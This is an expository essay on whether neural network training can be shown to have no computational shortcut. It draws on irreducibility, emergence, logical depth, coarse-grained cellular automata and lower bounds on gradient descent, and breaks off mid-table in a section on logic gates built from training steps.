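# Can the training of a neural network be verified as a computation without shortcuts?

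## What does it mean to ask whether training is free of shortcuts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps, until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Each step is ordinary arithmetic that starts from the result of the step before, so training looks like a computation that somebody has to carry out in order, with no way to skip ahead.

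Whether training has shortcuts is a question in the theory of computation. It is easy to confuse with the questions of whether an outsider can check that a given network came from the training its developer declared, and whether anyone can explain why the training went the way it did. Looking at the arithmetic of training makes the three easier to tell apart.

### The update rule and the full state

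The weights multiply the signals that pass between the network's units. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, so lower is better. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the slope of the loss as that weight grows. Going through all the data at every step would cost far too much, so developers compute the gradient on a small group of examples, the batch. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, then changes the weights by this rule:

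w_(t+1) = w_t − η · ∇L_B(w_t)

Here w_t is the list of all weights after t steps, and w_(t+1) is the list one step later. L_B is the loss averaged over the batch B, and ∇L_B(w_t) is its gradient at the current weights. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number the developer picks to control the step size. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if the slope of the loss for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.02. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batch.

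Under this rule the current weights and the batch fix the next weights completely. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, accordingly describe training as a dynamical system whose state is the list of weights, with the training data as its surroundings. That picture is too small for much real training, because many optimizers (the programs that apply the rule) have a memory. The standard example is momentum, which keeps a running total v of past gradients and moves the weights by that total:

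v_(t+1) = β · v_t + ∇L_B(w_t)

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · v_(t+1)

The number β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. The same batch can move the same weight in opposite directions, depending on v. Suppose two runs each have a single weight of exactly 1 and get a gradient of 1 from the next batch, with β = 0.9 and η = 0.1. In the first run v is 0, so it becomes 1 and the weight drops to 0.9. In the second run earlier batches had been pushing the weight up and v is −2, so it becomes −0.8 and the weight rises to 1.08. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so it stores twice as many numbers as the network has weights.

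The question about shortcuts therefore has to concern the full state, which is everything that determines the next training step: the weights, the optimizer memory, the position in the data order and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices). A developer who saved only the weights could not exactly resume a run that uses momentum, because the optimizer memory would be missing. From now on, "update rule" means the calculation that turns one full state and one batch into the next full state. The training trajectory is the ordered series of full states from initialization to the finished network, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of one of those states.

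*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small changes to the initial weights alter training, describes training as one map applied repeatedly, with an extra input at each step for batch sampling, random alterations of the examples, and hardware nondeterminism. The seed determines the sampling and the alterations. Hardware nondeterminism is harder to control, because a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can round the sum differently. An update rule with exactly one result must therefore also fix the order of the arithmetic.

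The figures that developers usually watch are a much poorer guide to a network's later abilities than its weights. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) studied thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, a small open-source language-model program. It found that states with similar loss, similar accuracy or the same step number could differ in their later abilities. An ability could also appear, decline and come back. These results show that the familiar short summaries of a network's state are not enough, but they don't rule out that another short summary would be enough.

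### One weight, fifty steps

A shortcut is a way to obtain a later state, or a stated property of it, with substantially less computation than running every step. ("Shortcut learning", a network's reliance on superficial cues in its data, such as the grass behind a cow, is a different matter.) Some training does have a shortcut. Take a network with one weight w and the quadratic loss ½ · a · w², where a is a positive constant. The gradient is a · w, so plain gradient descent gives w_(t+1) = (1 − ηa) · w_t. Each step multiplies the weight by the same number, and T steps multiply it by that number T times:

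w_T = (1 − ηa)^T · w_0

With w_0 = 1, ηa = 0.1 and T = 50, the final weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Repeated squaring (0.9², 0.9⁴, 0.9⁸ and so on) gives this in seven multiplications, without computing the 49 states in between. A run of a million steps would need only 25 multiplications. We can also use the formula to find properties of the run, such as when the weight first falls below 0.01, which a logarithm shows is at step 44.

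This shortcut works because the step is linear, so it only scales the weight, and the scaling factor never changes. With many weights and a fixed quadratic loss, a matrix replaces 1 − ηa and the shortcut still works. If each batch has its own value of a, the shortcut saves little work even with one weight, because the answer is then a product of T different factors, and multiplying them takes about as much work as the training run.

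Nonlinear networks lose the linearity as well. The smallest example has two weights in series, u and v, and should output 1 when its input is 1. Its output is u · v, its loss is ½(uv − 1)², and one step gives

u_new = u − η(uv − 1)v

v_new = v − η(uv − 1)u

Each weight's change now depends on the other weight. After one step, the weights are polynomials of degree 3 in the starting values. The degree is 9 after two steps and 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, after fifty, and the terms don't simplify to anything like a simple power. The gradient depends on all the weights, so each update also changes the next gradient. Stein and Raidl call the general phenomenon feedback. They write that in natural systems with this kind of feedback, it is often impossible to derive a useful formula for the detailed states, and researchers use simulation instead.

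The lack of a known formula is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists, though. Stein and Raidl also discuss the logistic map, x_(n+1) = r · x_n · (1 − x_n), which is used in population biology. The map is nonlinear, the degree of its polynomial doubles every round, and its output looks erratic. At r = 4, starting from 0.51 gives 0.53049 after ten rounds, while starting from 0.52 gives 0.99577. Yet for r = 4 there is an exact formula, x_n = sin²(2^n · arcsin √x_0), which gives the same 0.53049. It relies on a trigonometric identity that somebody had to notice. So nonlinearity explains why training generally has no formula that anyone can write down, but it does not establish that training has no shortcut.

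### Three claims that come apart

Someone who asks for a training run to be "verified" might want any of three things.

- **Step correctness:** each recorded state follows from the previous one by the declared update rule and data.
- **No faster route:** no method reaches the later state, or the property in question, with substantially less computation than the run itself.
- **Human understanding:** people can say why the states changed as they did, in terms they can follow.

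Step correctness is a property of a record, while the absence of a faster route is a property of a process, whether or not anyone recorded it. Understanding is something people have. Any one of the three can hold without the other two.

Suppose a developer trains the one-weight network above and records the weight as 1, 0.9, 0.8, when the third value should be 0.81. The record is wrong and the process has a shortcut, but everyone still understands why the weight shrinks.

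A training run can be correct without being free of shortcuts or easy to explain. An example is a linear model that predicts a price from a thousand unlabelled measurements and is trained on the same full data set for ten million steps. Every recorded step may be right, but a few dozen matrix multiplications can replace the whole run. The only explanation of why weight 417 rose for a while and then fell may be a table of a million numbers.

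Repeatedly applying a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles its input, is an example of the remaining case. Suppose we apply one to a number, then to the result, and so on, a million times. Cryptographers know no general way to skip ahead, and we will assume here that none exists. If a clerk copies one digit wrongly, the record is false, but the computation still has no shortcut. Even without that error, nobody could explain in human terms why the last output begins with a 7.

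The gap between correctness and understanding also appears outside toy cases. Stein and Raidl point out that researchers with the learning algorithm, the settings, the data and the source code have a complete representation of how the weights evolve. Researchers can rerun all of it, yet they still put great effort into explaining what they see, including grokking, in which a network that memorized its examples long ago suddenly begins to handle new ones.

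### Where the question comes from

The idea of a process with no shortcuts comes from the study of cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes in steps, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for setting that colour. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, contrasts rule 254, which fills the page with black, and rule 90, which draws a regular pattern, with rules 30 and 110. Rules 30 and 110 are no more complicated to state, but nobody seems able to get their nth row without working through the rows before it.

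The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave this behaviour its name, computational irreducibility. Much of theoretical physics, wrote Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, consists of shorter calculations that reproduce an outcome without tracing each step. Such calculations succeed when the person predicting can use more sophisticated computations than the system itself performs. A system that can act as a general-purpose computer leaves no such advantage. Wolfram printed seven cellular-automaton patterns and called the last four "probably" irreducible, a hedge worth remembering. Later Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, a book from 2002, drew the consequence that matters most for training: complete knowledge of the rule and the starting point need not make prediction cheap, since it may still take "almost as many steps" as the system's own evolution. Developers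 are in just this position, with the update rule and the initial state both in hand. (Zwirn finds Wolfram's original wording too loose and replaces it with a formal definition.)

*Weak Emergence* (1997), by the philosopher Mark Bedau, turns the same thought into a definition of emergence. It considers a system made of small parts, with a "microdynamic" that moves the parts from one moment to the next. A macrostate is a large-scale property that the parts together make up. It is weakly emergent if and only if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the microdynamic again and again. External conditions are the starting state plus whatever enters from outside, including chance events. In training, the update rule would be the microdynamic, the initial state and the batches would be the external conditions,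 and an ability such as adding three-digit numbers would be a macrostate.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* contrasts this with an automaton Bedau calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell with a living neighbour comes alive and nothing ever dies. A "short-cut" derivation is trivial for Spreading Life because living squares expand by one cell per step until they merge.

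Bedau means this as a fact about which derivations exist, not about how skilled people are at finding them. If someone later found a short-cut for the R pentomino, people would learn that its behavior had never been weakly emergent. A derivation by simulation also need not bring understanding, since Bedau grants that it can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that the definition counts patternless, random macrostates as emergent, and adds the requirement that the macrostate have a description shorter than a cell-by-cell listing. This requirement may well improve the account of emergence, but it makes no difference to shortcuts, since a random-looking outcome can be just as hard to reach early as an orderly one.

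Two writers have since applied these ideas to machine learning. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram trained small grids of cellular-automaton rules by random mutation, keeping any change that did not make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The method reached it by a different route each time, and most of the solutions had no recognizable mechanism, even though a person could build a simple solution by hand. Wolfram concludes that people can trace every step of such a system without getting a human-level explanation of it. However, his argument is mainly about the computation that a trained system performs, and a network with irreducible behaviour could in principle still have a training trajectory with a shortcut.

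*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) addresses the training trajectory itself. Starting from Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation", Havlík hypothesizes that a trained network's abilities can be derived only by realizing them through the gradual adjustments of training. (He prefers "realisation" to "simulation" because training a network produces the ability instead of modelling it.) He supports this with an analogy to cellular automata, the nonlinearity of networks, and the fact that no analytical method can predict what a network will learn from its data. The analogy is reasonable, but Bedau's condition requires that every derivation be a simulation, and Havlík shows at most that no other kind of derivation is known.

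The word "emergent" can't close that gap, because other researchers use it to mean nearly the opposite. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence, at a minimum, as a system coming to allow a new, often smaller description that still predicts its future, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking the molecules. In this sense, an emergent ability comes with something like a shortcut.

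The two usages conflict less than they seem to. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which every starting pattern that people try soon shrinks to a few stable or blinking remnants. After watching enough runs, an observer can predict without simulation that the next pattern won't grow forever. Bedau still calls the absence of growth weakly emergent, because he accepts only exact and certain derivations from the micro-level facts, and a generalization from past runs is neither. Such a generalization might be enough for someone who wants to know how a training run will end. Havlík's hypothesis could therefore be true of an ability that developers forecast quite well from earlier runs. Even many failed searches for a faster derivation wouldn't prove the hypothesis for that ability, though finding one would refute it.

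## When does a computation have no shortcut?

Wolfram claims in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes as much step-by-step work as running it. This is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't specify what counts as a step or what counts as going through one.

The number of steps a computation takes depends on the machine. The standard model is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A machine with one tape needs about l² steps to check whether a word of length l is a palindrome, because it has to run back and forth between the two ends. With a second tape to hold a copy, about l steps are enough. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives this example and two theorems about how step counts differ between machines. The first is that a one-tape machine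 can do in about T² steps whatever a many-tape machine does in T steps. The second is that for any machine there is another that does the same job a hundred or a thousand times faster, apart from the time it needs to read the input. Constant factors therefore don't matter in this theory, only whether the work grows like n, n² or 2^n as n increases.

The second problem is worse. Suppose a program runs rule 30 with black and white swapped in every row, and swaps them back only in the last row. It never writes down any row of rule 30 before the last one, so it does not go through the states of the system. But it does all the same work, and nobody would call it a shortcut. Anyone can disguise any computation this way, so on a literal reading of Wolfram, no computation would be irreducible.

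### A definition that allows for detours

A usable definition has to count such disguises as simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed one, but an early reader, Serge Grigorieff, found a counterexample, and Zwirn (2013) repaired the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. Let f(n) be the state of a system after n steps. The repaired definition is as follows.

1. An enumerating program computes f(n) by writing down f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). This is plain simulation.
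2. A program approximates the enumeration if it writes down values r_1, r_2, … in order, and a second program can quickly turn each r_i into f(i). "Quickly" means in at most about T(i)/i steps, where T(i) is the time that the fastest program of any kind takes to compute f(i).
3. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes it works by way of such an approximate enumeration.

When rule 30 starts from a single black cell, row n has up to 2n + 1 cells, so writing out all the rows up to n takes about n² steps. If no program can do better, a conversion is allowed about n²/n = n steps, roughly the time it takes to write out one row. Swapping the colours back can be done within that limit.

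Zwirn calls f strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every n, and simply irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition also covers sequences in which only some values have a shortcut, such as one that has the value 1 at every even place and the states of a strongly irreducible system at the odd places.

Zwirn uses the strong version to prove the result that Wolfram's slogan describes: no program computes f(n) faster than the best enumerating program, apart from a constant factor. By assumption, any program that computes f passes through approximations of all the earlier states. Inserting the conversions makes the program also write out f(1), f(2) and the rest. Each of the n conversions takes at most about T/n time, so together they add at most about T, and the running time grows by no more than a constant factor. The altered program is an enumerating program,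 so it can't be faster than the best one, and the original program can be faster by at most a constant factor.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that every possible program for f passes through the approximate states. To apply the theorem, someone has to show that this holds even for programs nobody has thought of, which looks at least as hard as showing directly that no program is faster. The definition also assumes that a fastest program exists. Some artificial problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one, and Zwirn sets those problems aside.

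The definition is also stricter than the question of shortcuts requires. A program that computes n! can multiply the numbers from 1 to n in any order, so it need not compute all the smaller factorials on the way. A process could similarly be computed without passing through all its earlier states, yet take as long as full simulation by every method. It would fail the definition even though no method is faster. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected a definition based on speed alone because it missed half of the intuition, but speed is all that matters for whether a training run could have been skipped.

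### Candidates without proofs

Some systems are clearly not irreducible. Every row of rule 158 follows the same simple pattern (1110011001100… in the odd rows), so a program can write row n directly in about n steps, while simulation takes about n². Rule 90 has a similar shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye could find none for rules 30 and 110, and they list both as candidates for irreducibility, along with the powers of 2 in base 10, the factorials, the nth prime number and the logistic map with a limited number of digits. They don't prove that any of these candidates is irreducible.

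Some of the candidates look like poor choices. Two years later Zwirn pointed out that a program for 3^n or 2^n can skip many of the smaller powers, since squaring 3^n gives 3^(2n). If the logistic map is computed to a fixed number of digits, it has only finitely many possible values, so it must eventually repeat one and enter a cycle, which is easy to extrapolate. Zwirn's newer candidates are harder to dismiss. One counts how many of the first n starting patterns of the Game of Life, in some fixed numbering, are still alive after n steps. But in 2023 Zwirn wrote that proofs for such candidates were out of reach, and that even the existence of irreducible functions was an open problem.

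A weaker statement has been proved for universal Turing machines, which can run any program put on their tape. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no general method can get such a machine's results much sooner than running it. Their proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved in about n² · log² n steps but not in n². A universal machine can run the programs for these problems with only a logarithmic slowdown, so a general way to get its results much sooner would solve the problems faster than the theorem allows. This rules out a shortcut that works for all programs and inputs, but it leaves open which particular programs lack one. Many programs have obvious shortcuts, such as one that counts to a million and prints the last number.

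### A single finished run

All of this concerns functions of n, where one program has to give the right answer for every n. It does not carry over to one finished computation. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program that produces a given result d is always something like "print d", so any single result has a shortcut if we count only the program's running time and not the time people spend finding the program. For example, a program that contains the final weights of a language model can output them at once, although someone had to train the model for months before anyone could write that program.

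Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the closest concept to irreducibility for a single object. It rules out the printing trick by considering only the shortest program that outputs a string. The length of that program is the string's algorithmic complexity, and the time it takes to run is, roughly, the string's logical depth. (The exact definition uses the running time of the fastest program that outputs the string and can't be compressed by more than a chosen number of bits.) A thousand repetitions of "01" are shallow because they have a short program that finishes quickly. A random string is also shallow, because it has no pattern to exploit and its shortest program, "print" followed by the string itself, runs quickly. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.

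Trained weights could be deep in this sense, because the training code and the seed take up little space compared with the weights. But the data may take up more space than the weights, and then a program that contains the weights and prints them could be shorter than one that contains the data and repeats the training. It is fairer to use the relative version of depth, which treats the data as given and considers the shortest program that turns the data into the weights. If that program is the training code, the depth of the weights is about the running time of the training.

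Nobody can compute logical depth in general, because no general method can find the shortest program for a string. The obvious approach is to run every program shorter than the best one so far and see whether any prints the string. Some will run for a very long time, and by Turing's theorem on the halting problem, no general method can tell which will ever stop. People can approach algorithmic complexity from above by finding ever shorter programs, although Abrahão and Zenil (2021) point out in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* that in general nobody can decide how close they have come. Depth has no such one-sided bound, because a newly found shorter program may run faster or slower than the old one.

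Depth also fails to capture part of irreducibility. The answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, which is never deep, but a sequence of such answers, one for each n, might still have no shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore did not base their definition on depth. The shortest program can differ from state to state, whereas irreducibility concerns one program that works for all states.

### Choosing a family of training runs

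To ask whether training has a shortcut, we have to name a family of runs. The definition fits most directly if we fix the network, the data and the initialization, and let n be the number of steps, so that f(n) is the full state after n steps. But this raises the same problem as the logistic map. If a computer stores the full state in a fixed number of bits and goes through the same data repeatedly, some full state must eventually recur, and from then on the run is a cycle. For very large n, we can then take a shortcut by working out where n falls in the cycle. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings of the weights alone, so the cycle may begin long after any real run would have ended. The shortcut is useless in practice, but it makes the run reducible under the definition. To avoid this, the network, the precision of its numbers or the data must grow with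 n.

The family could also consist of different data sets. A shortcut would then be a method that finds the weights training would produce on any data set, with less work than training. Or the family could consist of different initializations with the same data, and the shortcut would have to work for every initialization. In both cases the inputs are no longer just the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so "earlier states" has to mean earlier states of the same run instead of the answers for smaller n.

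The choice of family matters because the same run can have a shortcut in one family but not in another. The one-weight network with a quadratic loss has its shortcut in the family where every batch gives the same constant a. In the family where a can vary between batches, a general method has to read every value of a, even for a run in which they are all equal.

### The bacteria example and the demand for perfection

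Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that proving a well-chosen family of runs irreducible would rule out much less than people suppose. One of his examples is a population of bacteria that starts with a single cell, in which every bacterium splits in two each generation and none dies. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time performs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n. A program that doubles the total each generation performs n doublings. A program that computes 2^n by repeated squaring needs about log n multiplications. For n = 30, the three programs need 1,073,741,823 additions, 30 doublings and 7 multiplications, respectively.

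The lack of a formula is not enough to make a computation irreducible, though some people take irreducibility to mean that. In the example, even if nobody had found the formula, we could easily predict the adding program's result by running the doubling program, although both programs go through every generation.

The example also shows that programs with the same growth rate can differ in speed. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a clumsier version of the doubling program, which does more work but still in proportion to n. Its work grows at the same rate as the original's and far more slowly than that of the program that adds one by one. But the original always finishes first, and until n = 10 even the adding program is faster than the clumsy one. Zwirn's definition ignores such differences because it disregards constant factors. If someone found a way to train any network with a hundredth of the computation,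 developers would call it a shortcut, but training could still be irreducible in Zwirn's sense.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's general objection is that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover every case, extend over unlimited time or be fully precise. Which limit applies depends on how we make Wolfram's claim precise. Wolfram conjectured that almost any process that doesn't settle into something simple can act as a universal computer, which would make it subject to the halting problem. But the halting problem only means that no single algorithm can tell for every input whether the process will stop. Several algorithms together might still cover most of the inputs that anyone cares about, and a training run with a set number of steps always stops anyway. Zwirn's version of the claim concerns growth rates, so it guarantees nothing about short runs.

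On a third reading, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a hundred towns. Good approximate answers to many of these problems are easy to find, and Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba found approximate solutions in time that grew only in proportion to the size of the problem.

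Useful predictions are rarely perfect, and forecasters can grade them with the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes for each day, then averages over the days. For a choice between rain and sun, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two forecasters are both right on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. These imperfect scores don't make the weather unpredictable. By the same standard, a developer who can forecast a network's final loss to within one percent has predicted it, even if the forecast gives none of the weights.

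### Predictable at a distance

The best evidence for the point about precision comes from cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simplified versions of all 256 elementary rules by coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. They cut each row into blocks of N cells and gave every block a single new value, which throws information away. The attempt succeeds if the new values obey a rule of their own:

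P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x))

Here x is a row of cells, f^N is N steps of the original rule, P is the coarse-graining, and g is one step of the new rule. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then taking one step of the new rule.

Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. If we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three cells are black, the blocks obey rule 128, under which a cell is black in the next row only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Solid black regions therefore shrink from their edges at a constant rate, and we can predict when such a region will vanish without following the fine pattern around it.

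Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. They don't know whether they failed for a deep reason or just needed more computing power for the search, though they suspect the latter.

It is less clear how many of the 240 successes concern irreducible processes. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as the only proven case among the elementary rules, because it is universal. But their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, uses "irreducible" interchangeably with "undecidable", meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about the system's long-run behaviour. Zwirn's irreducibility is a different property, and rule 110 is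 only a candidate for it. The simplified version of rule 110 is also useless for prediction. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so that pattern can occur only in the starting row. If we call a block of five cells black when it matches this pattern and white otherwise, everything is white after one step of the new rule. This prediction is correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

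Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper has a better example, a universal automaton with 14 cell states by Albert and Culik. Part of its rule table was unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that the cell stays unchanged in those cases. Blocks of two cells then follow a four-state rule under which a block's state never changes. This coarse description shows three kinds of persistent structure but omits the more complicated events around them.

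The first paper also constructs a cellular automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Predicting the whole automaton is at least as hard as predicting rule 110, but the digits alone are as easy to predict as rule 128. So if irreducible processes exist, some of them have large parts that are easy to predict.

Israeli and Goldenfeld go further and expect almost every automaton to have a coarse version at a large enough scale. Part of their evidence is missing patterns like 01010, which yield only trivial predictions. A second test excluded such cases, and success still became more common as the rules became more compressible. Any fixed rule becomes more compressible as the blocks grow, so this result supports their expectation but doesn't prove it.

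### What survives of irreducibility

Several philosophers had built accounts of emergence on irreducibility, and Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses how they might respond. In a 2008 paper, Bedau limited weak emergence to cases where only simulation can give an accurate and complete derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that nobody predicts a physical system with perfect accuracy, so every physical system would count as emergent and the concept would be empty.

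That is fair for pinball machines and the weather. It is much less convincing for digital processes, which people often predict exactly. For example, the pattern for rule 158 gives every cell of every row correctly. Training is somewhere in between. Its states are digital, but a computer rounds after every operation, so computing 0.9⁵⁰ by repeated squaring may give a different last digit than fifty separate multiplications. Anyone who requires the last digit to match would have to reject even the shortcut for the one-weight network. Any claim that training has no shortcut therefore needs a stated tolerance.

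Bedau also suggests that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda has tried to measure the degree by how much computation a derivation takes. Hovda admits that this amount depends on the language used to describe the system and on how one counts steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi sees this as a serious loss for a theory that was supposed to hold for every observer. I think it matters little for training, since a developer can choose a unit, such as one arithmetic operation, and compare how many a forecast takes with how many the training run takes.

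The philosopher Philippe Huneman builds coarse-graining into the account from the start. He holds that the interesting emergent phenomena are unpredictable in detail but show stable regularities at a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the unpredictability in detail still holds only at perfect precision, and that if the regularities are what matter, someone has to decide how much coarse-graining to allow. Abrahão and Zenil derive a related limit mathematically. In their framework, whether a system's behaviour counts as emergent depends on the observer's formal theory. For some systems every such theory eventually fails, but this is guaranteed only as time goes to infinity, and an observer may well predict a finite stretch.

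Zwirn's position holds up best if it is limited to exact states. Coarse-graining doesn't refute it because, as Zwirn noted in 2013, the predictable properties leave out the small-scale details. In 2023, Zwirn divided emergence into an objective part, the absence of any algorithm that skips the steps, and a subjective part, the surprise of people who can't run the steps in their heads. A being that could run a few thousand steps almost instantly might not be surprised, but the process would be just as irreducible. However, Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the path from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there could be no way to understand consciousness. Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection succeeds here, because a process with irreducible details may still follow simple laws at a larger scale.

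The definition also covers coarse questions, because f can be any function with whole-number values, not just the full state. For example, f(n) could be the loss after n steps in hundredths, rounded to a whole number, or it could be 1 if the network can add three-digit numbers after n steps and 0 if it can't. A proof that such a function is strongly irreducible would rule out a general shortcut to the rounded loss or to the ability, so the complaint about full precision would no longer apply. But the proof would have to be about that function rather than the full state, because a summary can be easy to predict when the full state is not, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's letters and digits show.

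The objections about all cases and unlimited time still apply. A developer who wants to rule out shortcuts for million-step runs on a particular kind of data needs a lower bound on the work those runs require, which a growth rate alone does not provide.

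## Can anyone prove that a training run has no shortcut?

Finding one faster method is enough to show that a computation has a shortcut, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound, because it means that every method needs at least a certain number of operations.

Some lower bounds are easy to prove. A method that adds up n numbers has to read all of them, because otherwise changing an unread number wouldn't change its answer. Similarly, if every training example affects the final weights, any method that finds those weights must read every example. But this bound is very weak, because it doesn't rule out a method thousands of times faster than training. A network with a million weights needs several million operations to learn from one example, while reading an example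 of a thousand numbers takes only a thousand operations.

Researchers can prove much stronger bounds if they restrict the method. Suppose each input is a row of n bits, and its label depends on whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is odd or even. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, studied gradient descent on this task, using the gradient averaged over all possible inputs plus a tiny amount of random noise. They proved that for large n, a network of reasonable size stays within 2^(−n/10) of coin-toss accuracy unless it trains for at least 2^(n/10) steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps.

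This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't show that training lacks shortcuts. It shows that gradient descent takes a long time to reach a goal, not that its later states are hard to predict. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden positions from little more than n examples. With the theorem, anyone can also forecast the accuracy of such a training run without computing any of its steps.

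### Networks that run other programs

The best general argument against a universal shortcut is that training can work as a kind of computer. Abbe and Sandon designed networks in which ordinary gradient steps, with one example per step, carry out any efficient learning program. A program is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time).

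A learning program takes an example, calculates something from the example and the program's memory, and then changes some of that memory. Abbe and Sandon put the calculation into units that training can't alter. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function, which turns the sum into the unit's output. Their activation function gives 2 for every sum above 1.5 and −2 for every sum below −1.5. If 2 stands for true and −2 for false, a unit that adds two signals and subtracts 2 computes "and", because two trues give a sum of 2 and all other combinations give −2 or less. The activation function is flat at these sums, so the gradient for the weights leading into the unit is zero and a training step doesn't change them.

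The memory consists of other weights, whose signs represent bits. Control units determine whether a change in such a weight could affect the output at the current step. If it couldn't, the gradient is zero and the bit stays the same. If it could, and the network gives the wrong answer, the step multiplies the weight by exactly −1, which flips the bit. A right answer produces no gradient, so the network can't store anything from that example. The network therefore guesses at random during the learning phase and learns from about half of the examples. It needs roughly twice as many examples as the original program and reaches almost the same accuracy.

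The construction also works for programs unrelated to learning. If the person supplying the data always attaches the label that the network does not output, the memory can change at every step, and training runs whatever program the designer put into the weights.

Suppose someone had a universal predictor, which takes any network with its initial weights and data and returns the trained network much faster than training would. They could turn any efficient program into a network, give it to the predictor and read off the program's result early. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out, just as it rules out a general way to get a universal Turing machine's results much sooner. So a universal predictor can save at most the time added by running a program through network training instead of directly.

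### How much speed-up the argument leaves open

Running a program by training a network can take far more computation than running it directly. Abbe and Sandon's network has about one unit for each gate in a logic circuit that computes one step of the program, and every training step involves the whole network. Suppose a program has a million bits of memory but accesses only a hundred of them per step. Its network needs at least a million units, so each training step does about 10,000 times as much work as a step of the program. A predictor 1,000 times faster than training would still be slower than running the program, so it would not contradict the assumption that the program has no shortcut.

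The argument also involves a fixed overhead, which complexity theory ignores. Abbe and Sandon calculate that their network needs at least 10^79 memory parts, which they call "impractically large". A different activation function would reduce this to about 1,000. With the original function, the argument rules out almost none of the speed-ups that a developer could want.

The construction also doesn't tie the difficulty to the number of training steps. A program that runs for a year on each of a hundred examples can become an enormous, deep network that trains for about two hundred steps. Nearly all the work then happens inside the steps, as signals pass through the layers. A predictor may fail on this network only because nobody can evaluate such a network quickly. The designer could instead spread the work over many steps of a smaller network by letting the program ignore new examples while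 it calculates.

### Logic gates made of training steps

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, put the computation into the sequence of steps itself. Their main example is a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier with no hidden units at all, and they extend the result to neural networks with one hidden layer. In its simplest version, with a learning rate of 1, the classifier has this update rule:

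if y · (w · x) < 1, add y · x to w; if y · (w · x) > 1, leave w unchanged

Here w is the list of weights, x is a training example and y is its label, +1 or −1. A weight of 1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a bit that has no value yet. Two training examples, both labeled +1, are enough to compute "not" on a weight. One example has 4 in that weight's position, the other has −2, and both have zeros elsewhere.

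| Weight at the start | After the example with 4 | After the example with −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 | −1 (false) |
| −1 (false) | 3 | 1 (true) |

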